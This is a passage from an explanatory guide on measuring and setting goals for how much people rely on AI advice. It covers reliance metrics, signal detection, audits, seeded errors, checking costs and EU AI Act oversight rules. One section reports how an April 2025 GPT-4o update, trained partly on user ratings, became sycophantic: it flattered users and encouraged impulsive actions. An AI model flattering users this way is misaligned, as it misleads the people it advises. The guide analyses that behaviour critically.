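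In that experiment, people who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to switch to its right answers, but also slightly more likely to give up their own right answers for its wrong ones. People with higher trust were therefore more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

People may rely heavily on a system they say they distrust. Students in the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still used it a great deal. They trusted human experts more than AI but consulted them less, apparently because social barriers discouraged them from asking.

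In another apparent example, participants in an experiment by Jones and colleagues rated an unhelpful AI adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability yet followed its advice on 61% of the final questions, but many of those who followed it may simply have agreed with it already. The questions had two options, so about half of the participants probably favoured the adviser's answer before they talked to it. If it persuaded 21% of the others, the figure given earlier for an adviser that had always been wrong, the total would be about 61%.

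The correlation between trust and reliance can be just as hard to interpret. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, it was 0.43 across all participants but −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups. The overall correlation can be positive despite negative ones within groups when the groups with more trust also rely more, but these groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance. The figures are therefore difficult to reconcile, and a team shouldn't base decisions on them.

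### Counting right and wrong decisions

Behavioural measures need to record whether the AI was right, and some also need the answer the user gave before seeing the advice. Suppose freelancers have to decide whether each of 200 expenses is tax-deductible. For each one, they answer yes or no, see a chatbot's answer, and then give a final answer.

| First answer | Chatbot's answer | Cases | Final answer follows the chatbot |
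|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 |

Schemmer and colleagues base two measures on the second and third rows, where the user's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which users switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which users keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

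$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{36}{60} = 60\%, \qquad \mathrm{RSR} = \frac{25-9}{25} = 64\%$$

The same table gives the other common measures, including the agreement and switch fractions that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction (final answers that match the AI's) | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Switch fraction (disagreements in which the user switched) | 45 of 85 | 53% |
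| Final accuracy | 152 of 200 | 76% |
| Over-reliance rate | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | 24 of 160 | 15% |

The agreement fraction equals the chatbot's accuracy, although the users accepted 60% of its mistakes.

RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the user already agreed with the AI. Of the 24 wrong answers that users accepted, 15 matched their own first answer, so the chatbot led users to change a right answer to a wrong one only nine times. A team should count all 24 to learn how many errors reach a tax return, but only the nine to learn how often its chatbot misleads people.

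Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone, since a user who never switches has a perfect RSR. Without highlighting, people in Schemmer and colleagues' study switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to right advice 29.6% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right. That makes their RSR of 71.9% poor evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it that way. With highlighting, people switched to wrong advice 30.6% of the time and to right advice 38.9% of the time, which suggests they could tell the two apart slightly. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only one measure would have made the examples look either helpful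 or harmful.

Asking for a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, so the test doesn't show how people behave in the ordinary product. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answers from people who did the same task without AI. A team could also ask a random part of its test group for a first answer, then check whether those people accept advice at a different rate than the rest.

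### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory measures users' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones separately from their general readiness to accept outputs. It needs only *H*, the share of right outputs users accept, and *F*, the share of wrong outputs they accept, so users don't have to give their own answers first.

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the user an impression of how right it seems, and that the user accepts the output if the impression is strong enough. Right outputs tend to make stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong outputs, in standard deviations. The bias term *c* shows how strong an impression the user needs before accepting an output.

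$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of zero means no discrimination. A negative *c* means the user leans towards accepting, and a positive *c* towards rejecting.

In the expenses test, *H* is 0.85 and *F* is 0.60. That gives a *d′* of 1.04 − 0.25, or about 0.78, and a *c* of about −0.64. The two users in the first section both accepted 80 of 100 answers, but User A has a *d′* of 0 and User B has one of about 2.5.

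Applying these formulas to the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues leads to the same conclusion as the earlier comparison of acceptance rates. Adding separate verdicts and explanations to the overall advice barely changed *d′* (from about 0.31 to 0.38) but moved *c* from about −0.31 to −0.56.

In small samples, users may accept every correct output, which makes *z*(*H*) infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of outputs accepted and 1 to the total when calculating both *H* and *F*.

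### Relying the wrong amount or on the wrong cases

In the expenses test, the over-reliance rate (60%) is four times the under-reliance rate (15%), which suggests people trusted the chatbot too much. But they got 152 answers right and would have got 160 by accepting all its advice, which suggests they trusted it too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definitions produce these contradictions because they mix up two problems: following the AI too often or too rarely, and following it on the wrong cases.

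Their method compares real users with ideal decision-makers who choose between the person's first answer and the AI's.

| Decision-maker | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 45 of 85 | 152 |
| Always follows the AI | 85 of 85 | 160 |
| Follows the AI as often as real users, but on the best cases | 45 of 85 | 170 |
| Always picks the better answer | 60 of 85 | 185 |

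The ideal decision-maker gets 185 answers right, because both the person and the AI were wrong on the other 15. Someone who follows the AI in only 45 disagreements instead of 60 gets at least 15 fewer answers right, even if they choose the best 45. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. Real users lose another 18 right answers by following the AI in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the most right answers that combining the person and the AI could add to the score of whichever does better alone. Here that is 185 − 160 = 25 answers, so the losses are 0.60 and 0.72.

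No real person could pick the better answer every time, so this calculation overstates what people can achieve. Guo and colleagues also use a more cautious version that groups similar cases and assumes the ideal decision-maker knows only which answer tends to be better in each group.

A reanalysis of the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good. In a study of predictions about re-arrest, asking people to decide first reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss. It brought their overall reliance closer to the right level but didn't help them see when the AI was likely to be wrong.

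A team can use this split to decide what to try next. If reliance loss is large, the team can tell users how accurate the system is overall. If discrimination loss is large, users need information about the individual case, such as a source they can check. The two losses are not independent, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, so a change aimed at one will probably affect the other. The method also requires first answers and a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a user who edits a draft.

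### Current research practice

Researchers still don't agree on what to measure. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they examined. Ten studies take the "traditional" view and measure only whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view, which uses RAIR and RSR and leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed at first. The remaining two take the "dominance" view and measure whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

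The choice can change a result dramatically. Each of these figures is a defensible "over-reliance rate" for the expenses test.

| What it counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Right first answers given up, out of those that met wrong advice | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all disagreements | 9 of 85 | 11% |
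| Right first answers given up, out of all cases | 9 of 200 | 4.5% |

Anyone comparing two studies should therefore check which denominator each one used. More of the 22 studies reported over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (eight).

Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most examined one-off decisions rather than reliance that develops over time. The results may not apply to an accountant who uses the same tool every day and is responsible for the outcome.

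The metrics are also designed for outputs that are either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject. But an email drafted by a language model may contain four correct facts and one mistake, and the user may rewrite half of it. One workaround is to treat each factual claim as a separate output and record whether the user kept, changed or deleted it.

### What acceptance rates hide

A live product records what users accept but usually not whether it was right. If the system is right with probability *a*, the acceptance rate is

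$$A = aH + (1-a)F$$

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and users accept 92% of its answers. As with Users A and B in the first section, they might accept 92% of right and wrong answers alike, or 96% of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones. If users went from rejecting every wrong answer to accepting every one, the acceptance rate would rise by only five points, and a better model could cause a similar rise.

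Nkoom (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, proposes reading the acceptance rate of an AI home-search tool alongside other records, such as how often users override a recommendation, how often they open its explanation, and how well the homes they visited suited them. Nkoom regards high acceptance with little use of explanations as the most reliable sign of badly calibrated trust. The paper doesn't test this, and the same pattern would appear if the recommendations were excellent and users had learned they could skip the explanations.

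Commercial success isn't evidence that users' trust is calibrated. Nkoom reports that people who used conversational search on the property site Redfin were 47% more likely to request a tour, but notes that keener buyers may have chosen to use it.

### Finding the right answers in a live product

The most direct solution is to audit a random sample of outputs. Experts mark each output as right or wrong without seeing what the users did, and the team then looks up which outputs users accepted. This gives *H* and *F* for ordinary use.

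Experts must mark outputs very accurately when the AI's errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and users accept ten of them, an over-reliance rate of 20%. If the experts also mark 1% of the right outputs as wrong, they add about ten cases, nearly all of which users will have accepted. The measured rate is then about 19 of 60, or 32%. A second expert should therefore check every output that the first marks as wrong.

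Seeded errors are mistakes the team plants in the system's answers so that it doesn't have to search for real ones. The team recruits users who agree that some answers over the next month may contain planted mistakes, but doesn't tell them which. Seeded errors should copy mistakes the system has really made, because obvious errors would test very little. The software has to reveal each one before it can do harm, for example after a freelancer accepts a wrong tax rate but before she files her return. The test should also include correct answers, because a user who rejects everything will catch every seeded error.

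People who know they are being tested with planted errors will probably be more careful than usual, so the test is likely to underestimate over-reliance. Planting too many errors makes this worse by teaching users that the system is unreliable. The team can check for both problems by comparing how often people catch planted errors with how often they catch real ones in an audited sample.

Checking and editing are easier to record. A system can log whether users open a source, how long they spend on an answer, and what they change. None of this proves that someone relied on the answer sensibly, since an edit, for example, may only improve the style. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also points to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim weakly, so a click on a link doesn't prove that the user checked the claim successfully. These records become more useful once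 an audit shows whether users check wrong answers more often than right ones, and whether those who check catch more mistakes.

Later corrections, such as an amended tax return, a reversed payment or a reopened support ticket, can reveal errors that everyone missed at first. They arrive late and cover only mistakes that someone eventually noticed. They also provide almost no evidence of under-reliance, because rejecting a right answer rarely leads to a correction. Corrections could fall because users are catching more errors early, or because nobody is catching them at all.

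### How many errors a team needs

Only wrong outputs provide evidence about over-reliance. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

wrong outputs. For an over-reliance rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is 246. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the team has to audit about 4,900 outputs to find that many.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but several decisions by one user are not. Someone who accepts everything contributes five acceptances that reveal little more than one would. If each user contributes *k* wrong outputs, the team should multiply *n* by

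$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* is 0 if a user's decisions are no more alike than those of different users, and 1 if they are all the same. With five wrong outputs per user and a *ρ* of 0.2, the number rises by 80%, to 443.

| AI's error rate | Outputs to audit, one wrong output per user | Outputs to audit, five per user |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,230 | 2,215 |
| 5% | 4,920 | 8,860 |
| 1% | 24,600 | 44,300 |

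Better models make over-reliance harder to measure because they produce fewer wrong outputs. Comparing two designs is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in over-reliance from 20% to 15%, a team needs about 900 independent wrong outputs for each design. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the team would have to audit about 18,000 outputs per design to find that many.

Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing cases so that the AI is wrong a quarter or half of the time. But people who see that many mistakes may rely on the AI less than users of a more accurate product would, so the resulting rate may not apply to ordinary use.

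Auditing a larger share of low-confidence outputs reduces the number of audits needed, but only modestly. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time overall, and half of its errors fall among the 10% of outputs with the lowest confidence. One in four of those outputs is then wrong, compared with one in 36 of the rest. But the team still needs to find some errors in high-confidence outputs, because users may treat them differently. If over-reliance is about 20% in both groups, and each group is weighted by its share of all errors, the best mix requires about 3,900 audited outputs instead of 4,900.

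Seeded errors save much more work. If 100 volunteers each see three seeded errors, the team gets 300 wrong outputs without an audit. With the same *ρ* of 0.2, these give about as much information as 214 independent ones, enough to estimate a 20% rate to within about 5.4 percentage points.

A team with a very accurate model can also measure accepted errors as a share of all outputs. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and users accept 20% of its mistakes, 1% of all outputs are accepted errors. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent outputs. That margin is wide relative to the rate itself, since the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. A low rate also doesn't show whether the model makes few mistakes or users catch most of them. But the team needs this rate to weigh the consequences of the mistakes users accept.

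## Setting trust goals for a product

An over-reliance rate of 25% might be harmless in a tool that suggests email subject lines but intolerable in one that calculates drug doses, so a team that measures the rate must still decide what rate it can accept. A trust goal records that decision. It states how users should rely on the system for a given kind of task, how far they may depart from that, and how the team will measure any departure.

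*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* argues that what matters is whether users recognise when a system is more or less reliable. A target such as "raise average trust to 5.5 out of 7" doesn't measure this.

### From decisions to limits

A team can set its goals in six steps.

1. List the decisions people make with the output. "Uses the chatbot for tax" is too broad, while "claims an expense" and "files the total" are decisions.
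2. Estimate how often the system is right for each decision.
3. Estimate the cost of accepting a wrong output, of checking an output, and of rejecting a right one.
4. Decide which outputs users should accept, which they should check, and which the product shouldn't show at all.
5. Set limits on over-reliance and under-reliance for each task and group of users.
6. Name an owner for each limit, and write down what the owner will do if users exceed it.

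The second step needs a separate figure for each decision because accuracy can vary widely between them. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work. One model was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% of the time on reconciliation, checking whether a closing balance matches a list of transactions. It was about as accurate as a coin toss at telling whether there was a discrepancy, and much less accurate at finding the amount.

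A successful demonstration is even weaker evidence. Ahuja tested all 72 combinations of task, model and setup, and 57 got at least one case completely right. Only 32 also met four stricter requirements: 99% accuracy, the same output every time, quotations that appear in the source, and confidence scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones.

A team can estimate how much effort a check takes by timing its users. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes recording the time and effort a programmer spends between seeing a suggestion and accepting, changing or rejecting it. The paper warns against simply trying to shorten this time, since a programmer who decides quickly may have accepted a faulty change without looking. The harm from an accepted error is harder to estimate, but past corrections, such as amended tax returns, are a reasonable place to start.

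### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an output has a probability *q* of being right, and accepting it when it is wrong loses *L* minutes. A check takes *c* minutes and catches a share *d* of the errors. Without the check, the average loss is (1 − *q*)*L*. With it, the user always spends *c* and still loses *L* on the errors that the check misses, so checking is better when

$$c + (1-q)(1-d)L < (1-q)L$$

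This simplifies to *c* < (1 − *q*)*dL*, or

$$q < 1 - \frac{c}{dL}$$

If a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, the threshold is about 96% for an error that wastes an hour and 75% for one that wastes ten minutes. The 80% is an assumption, which a team should replace with the result of a seeded-error test. If checks caught only 40% of errors, the thresholds would fall to about 92% and 50%.

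The rule also assumes that fixing a caught error takes almost no time. If the fix takes ten minutes, catching an error that would have wasted an hour saves only 50 minutes, and the threshold drops from 96% to 95%. Checking can also lead users to reject right answers. If they rejected 5% of them and lost ten minutes each time, that alone would lower the threshold to about 95%.

Here is the rule applied to the accuracy Ahuja measured, averaged over all models and setups. The costs are invented, and every example assumes the same two-minute check.

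| Task | AI right | Error costs 10 minutes | Error costs 1 hour | Error costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fields from a document | 100% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Screening names against a list | 98.3% | Accept | Accept | Check |
| Summarising a long document | 96.4% | Accept | Accept | Check |
| Classifying clients under a regulation | 88.9% | Accept | Check | Check |
| Comparing documents | 88.1% | Accept | Check | Check |
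| Reconciling balances | 79.9% | Accept | Check | Check |

Name screening probably belongs in the last column, because a missed match can breach regulations. The perfect score in the first row is also somewhat doubtful, because Ahuja generated those documents with a script, and they were cleaner than the scans and untidy tables a real office receives.

Confidence scores can reduce how much output people need to check. Ahuja calculated how much a person would have to review, starting with the least confident output, to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the tool stated no confidence, the reviewer had to check everything because there was no way to tell what to skip. Requiring sources and a stated confidence cut the share to 49%. Having the model also check its own work cut it to 44% but took nearly twice as long. Ahuja concludes that this self-check made the results less safe, which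 isn't clear from the data, since errors stayed below the limit on new cases in 17 of 20 configurations without it and 16 of 20 with it. The calculation also appears to assume that reviewers catch every error in the output they check.

A long output needs more checking than a short one. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. A reviewer who finds no errors must have checked 5 claims in a 10-claim document to be at least 80% sure that it has no false claims, and 40 claims in an 80-claim document. A team that lets its chatbot write longer reports should therefore raise its estimate of *c*.

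A product team may also have to choose between a quick check and a thorough one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models checks in automated systems, compares each level of checking with the level below it. Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and catches 95% of errors, while a quick one takes two minutes and catches 80%. The extra eight minutes catch another 15% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the thorough check is worthwhile only when a missed error would waste about nine hours or more.

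### Making the check worthwhile for the user

Product teams can change *c* and *d*. Suppose the freelancer's chatbot gives the right answer for 90% of expenses, and a wrong claim loses her an hour. If she has to search for the rule herself, a check takes four minutes and catches half of the errors. If the chatbot links to the exact paragraph, a check takes two minutes and catches 80%.

| For 100 expenses | Time checking | Time lost to errors | Total |
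|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 minutes | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Checks without the link | 400 minutes | 300 minutes | 700 minutes |
| Checks with the link | 200 minutes | 120 minutes | 320 minutes |

Without the link, following advice to "always check" would take her more time than it saved, and she would be right to ignore it. A limit on over-reliance is realistic only if the product makes checking worth the effort.

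The person who checks the AI's output may also not be the one who loses the most from a mistake. When an error slips through, a clerk might lose ten minutes while the firm loses an hour. Checking might then stop being worthwhile for the clerk once the AI is right more than 75% of the time, but for the firm only above 96%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clerk has no reason to check, even though the firm would benefit.

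Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, analyse this conflict mathematically. In their model, even perfectly rational workers with no bias towards machines check too little for the institution's purposes. A small difference in how well workers spot errors can also determine whether they check the AI's work at all, and a better AI can make some workers less useful to the institution because they stop checking. The model is theoretical and its parameters are illustrative, but it is a reason to ask who bears the burden of checking before treating over-reliance as a mistake that more education will fix. For example, the firm could give the clerk paid time for checks.

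### A bookkeeping assistant's goals

A hypothetical assistant for freelancers and accountants reads invoices, suggests which expenses to claim and calculates the tax due. Freelancers' checks catch 80% of errors. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Decision | AI right | Cost of an accepted error | Cost of a check | Check if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record a domestic invoice | 95% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 87.5% |
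| Record a foreign invoice | 60% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 87.5% |
| Claim an expense | 90% | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 95.8% |
| File the tax total | 95% | 180 minutes | 5 minutes | 96.5% |

Domestic invoices don't need a check. Checking 1,000 of them would take 1,000 minutes and prevent 40 errors, which would have cost 400.

For foreign invoices, the team should also consider what happens if the user ignores the AI. Suppose typing in an invoice by hand takes two minutes and goes wrong 2% of the time. Including time lost to errors, an invoice takes an average of 4 minutes if the user accepts the AI's answer unchecked, about 2.4 if she checks and corrects it, and 2.2 if she types it in herself. Because typing takes the least time, the assistant should leave the amount blank. Checking its answer becomes the better choice once its accuracy passes 67%.

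For expenses, the team needs to use the costs of mistakes to limit the share of wrong suggestions that users accept. If 100 of the AI's 1,000 suggestions are wrong and users accept a quarter of those 100, 25 wrong claims get through. The team decides it can tolerate this, so it sets the limit at 25%. Freelancers who checked every suggestion would still accept 20% of the wrong ones, so this limit lets them skip only about one check in 16. Accountants catch 95% of errors when they check, so the team gives them a lower limit of 10%.

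The tax total needs a stricter limit. The assistant gets 50 totals wrong in every 1,000, and the team wants users to file no more than eight of them, which means an over-reliance rate of at most 16%. Freelancers can't achieve that with a check that misses 20% of errors, however careful they are. The team adds a comparison between declared income and bank deposits, which catches half of what the first check misses and cuts the lowest achievable rate to 10%. Without such a feature, the team would have to improve the model, relax the limit or stop offering the total.

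| Decision | Users | Intended use | Over-reliance limit | Under-reliance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic invoice | Everyone | Accept without checking | None while accuracy is above 90% | 5% |
| Foreign invoice | Everyone | Type in by hand; the assistant shows no amount | – | – |
| Expense | Freelancers | Read the linked rule, then decide | 25% | 10% |
| Expense | Accountants | Check from knowledge or the linked rule | 10% | 5% |
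| Tax total | Freelancers | Check the figures and compare income with bank deposits | 16% | 5% |

The limits on under-reliance stop the team from meeting the other limits by frightening users. Suppose rejecting a correct suggestion about an expense wastes ten minutes. Per 1,000 suggestions, each percentage point of over-reliance then wastes 60 minutes, and each point of under-reliance wastes 90. A warning that cut over-reliance by ten points would waste more time than it saved if it raised under-reliance by seven.

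Separate limits for each group also matter, because a combined rate can hide a problem in a smaller group. Suppose accountants handle 80% of the wrong suggestions and accept 8% of those, while freelancers handle the rest and accept 45%. The combined rate is about 15%, which looks respectable even though freelancers are far over their limit.

Finally, each limit needs an owner and a response. Google PAIR's *User Needs + Defining Success*, a worksheet from Google's People + AI Research group, has a useful template: if a metric for a feature passes a threshold, "we will" take a specific action. For this product, one entry might read:

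> If freelancers accept more than 25% of the wrong expense suggestions in the monthly seeded-error test, the head of the expenses feature will turn off one-click claiming within two days and keep it off until a new test shows the rate is below 25%.

With 300 seeded errors from 100 volunteers, as in the earlier example, the result would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The team should decide before the first test whether to act at 25% or wait for a clear breach at 31%, because waiting will be easier to justify once the results are in.

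Another question on the worksheet is whether a metric will still represent success on day 1,000. This one might not, because the assistant could improve. If an update made it correct on 97% of expenses, its accuracy would be above the checking threshold, and checking every suggestion would waste freelancers' time. The team could then ask them to check only low-confidence suggestions. It should redo the calculation after every major update.

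### What published guidance asks for

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, published in 2025, addresses similar questions without the arithmetic. It is for products whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a company database. Teams first assess what mistakes the AI makes, what happens when users accept them, and which users are most at risk. Microsoft suggests imagining the resulting news headline. In its example, "product X" has a high risk because missing information could lead to expensive business decisions and its users are new to their jobs.

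The team then works towards three design goals: giving users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signalling when they should verify an answer, and making verification easier. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived these goals from obstacles they had seen in several studies. The last two correspond to steps in the checking rule, since a good signal shows users where *q* is low and easier verification reduces *c*. But the framework has no numerical targets, so two teams could disagree about whether the same product's risk is "high".

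Microsoft warns that many measures against over-reliance can backfire, and one of its own suggestions did so in a later experiment. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) described highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer as promising, but in the experiment with shaded words, described in the section on confidence, people agreed more often with both right and wrong answers. Microsoft also notes that rare mistakes may be harder for users to detect, so a team whose model has improved should measure *d* again instead of assuming that users still catch the same share of errors.

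*Explainability + Trust*, from Google PAIR's guidebook, comes closer to a trust goal. It describes the aim as getting users to trust a system in some situations and double-check it in others, and recommends more detailed explanations when the stakes are high. The worksheet's template leaves the threshold for the team to fill in. However, the guidebook's suggested interview questions cover what would increase the user's trust, but not when the user should trust the system less.

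An earlier Microsoft measure relies entirely on users' opinions. Wang and Moulden (2021), in *AI Trust Score*, asked business users to respond to statements about a feature, such as whether it helped them work efficiently and whether they understood when to use it. Their answers can reveal that a feature is confusing, but a persuasive system that was often wrong could still score well.

| Guidance | What the team measures | Numerical target |
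|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's framework | Level of risk, and whether design measures work | None |
| Google PAIR | A metric the team chooses | A blank for the team to fill in |
| AI Trust Score | Users' responses to statements | None in its published summary |
| Nkoom | Share of people who override a seeded error | At least 60% |
| Ahuja | Accuracy, consistency, sources and confidence | 99% accuracy, among others |

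Of these, only Nkoom sets a number for users' reliance. In the suggested test of a home-search tool, the AI recommends a home that breaks one of the user's stated conditions. If fewer than 60% of participants override the recommendation, the team should improve the explanations before launch. Nkoom doesn't derive the 60% threshold, which would allow an over-reliance rate of 40%. The test has only 24 participants, so a result of 60% could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Ahuja's targets apply to the system alone and reflect one practitioner's view of what regulated firms need.

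### The GPT-4o update

Pursuing a goal because it is easy to measure can make a product worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

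For example, suppose the freelancer asks whether she can deduct a family holiday because she answered a few work emails during it. She would rate the answer long before the tax authority ruled on the deduction. If 80% of users like the answer "yes" and 40% like "no", training on ratings favours "yes".

OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. The company had compared ratings, preferences and usage for the new and old versions among a small group of users. Those users liked the new version, but user approval was part of what the training had rewarded, so it was poor evidence that the model had improved. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because users had responded well.

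Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which is another example of features that need testing together. The account is OpenAI's own early assessment and doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings, but it shows why a trust goal needs a measure that doesn't improve just because users approve. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

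In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually discover that an answer was wrong, but it will help less with advice about personal conflicts, where they may never find out.

Other plausible goals have similar weaknesses.

| Goal | A way to meet it without helping users |
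|---|---|
| Higher average trust | Make the tone friendlier |
| More suggestions accepted | Remove warnings, or make rejecting harder |
| More suggestions overridden | Release a worse model |
| Less time spent on review | Encourage users to approve without reading |
| More clicks on sources | Hide the key sentence behind a link |

### Adoption targets

Companies usually want people to use their AI products more, and an adoption target can conflict directly with a trust goal. Suppose freelancers accept 95% of the bookkeeping assistant's right suggestions about expenses and 25% of its wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 88%, and a manager asks for 92%. Reaching that target would look like progress, but if acceptance of right suggestions stayed the same, over-reliance would have to rise from 25% to 65%, adding 40 wrong claims per 1,000 suggestions.

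Some older advice treats low trust as a fault to correct. *Why people may not trust your AI, and how to fix it*, a Microsoft post by Collisson, Hardiman and Miner, starts from the problem that people hesitate to trust AI. Whether that hesitation needs fixing depends on how good the AI is. Nkoom warns that a rise in property-tour requests doesn't prove users are satisfied, but still recommends Redfin's increase as a minimum target.

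A team should probably expect some drop in use in the short term if it warns users honestly about possible errors. In the medical experiment described earlier, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again. According to Google PAIR's guidebook, telling users that a prediction may be wrong might reduce their trust in that prediction, but they may use the product more in the long run because they are disappointed less. The guidebook gives no figures for this.

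One solution is to count adoption only while the trust limits are met. The bookkeeping team could report how many correct suggestions users accepted, leaving out any month in which over-reliance exceeded its limit. The person responsible for the limit should also be able to delay a launch, and their bonus shouldn't depend on adoption.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

European law will require providers of some products to consider over-reliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the AI Act calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux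 and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act naming this bias.

Article 14 sets no maximum over-reliance rate. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since a person can know about it and still not know which of today's 50 outputs is wrong. The rule for some biometric identification systems is more concrete and requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96%.

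These requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

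The bookkeeping assistant would probably not count as high-risk. A company with a high-risk product could still use the six steps to prepare. The Act divides oversight measures between the provider and the organisation that uses the system, so the two would need to agree on who is responsible for each limit. For example, the provider controls what appears on the screen, but the organisation decides how many cases each employee has to review in an hour.

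### Whether trust is the right target

Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol object to the whole approach in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026). They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the AI was justified, but that is weak evidence that they made a good decision. Perhaps they should have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

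Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, where they are not. Trust calibration needs a fixed standard of correctness, which large-world problems often lack. The AI may even change what the user wants, and with it the standard for judging the advice. Benk and Sokol add that researchers often deal with this by turning a messy real decision into an artificial one with a right answer.

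They would like AI to help people with more than the final choice. It could also help them work out their goals and options, and choose how to decide, for example by following a rule or taking a small first step. They cite Tim Miller's work on "evaluative AI", a design that gives users evidence for and against the options they are considering instead of recommending an answer.

This objection is right about a real danger in the first step of the procedure. If the freelancer asks whether to turn her business into a company, the team can't sensibly write "AI right: 90%" beside that decision. Even if the chatbot correctly calculates that she would save £900 a year in tax, she might regret the change because she hates paperwork.

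The best reply is to limit trust goals to the parts of a decision that someone can check. The £900 figure, the filing deadlines and the fees are each either right or wrong, and the freelancer needs to know how far to rely on them. Evaluative AI doesn't remove this need, because a list of arguments for and against forming a company helps her only if its facts are correct or she can spot the ones that aren't. Benk and Sokol don't argue that trust is irrelevant. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and recording an invoice is a very well-defined one.

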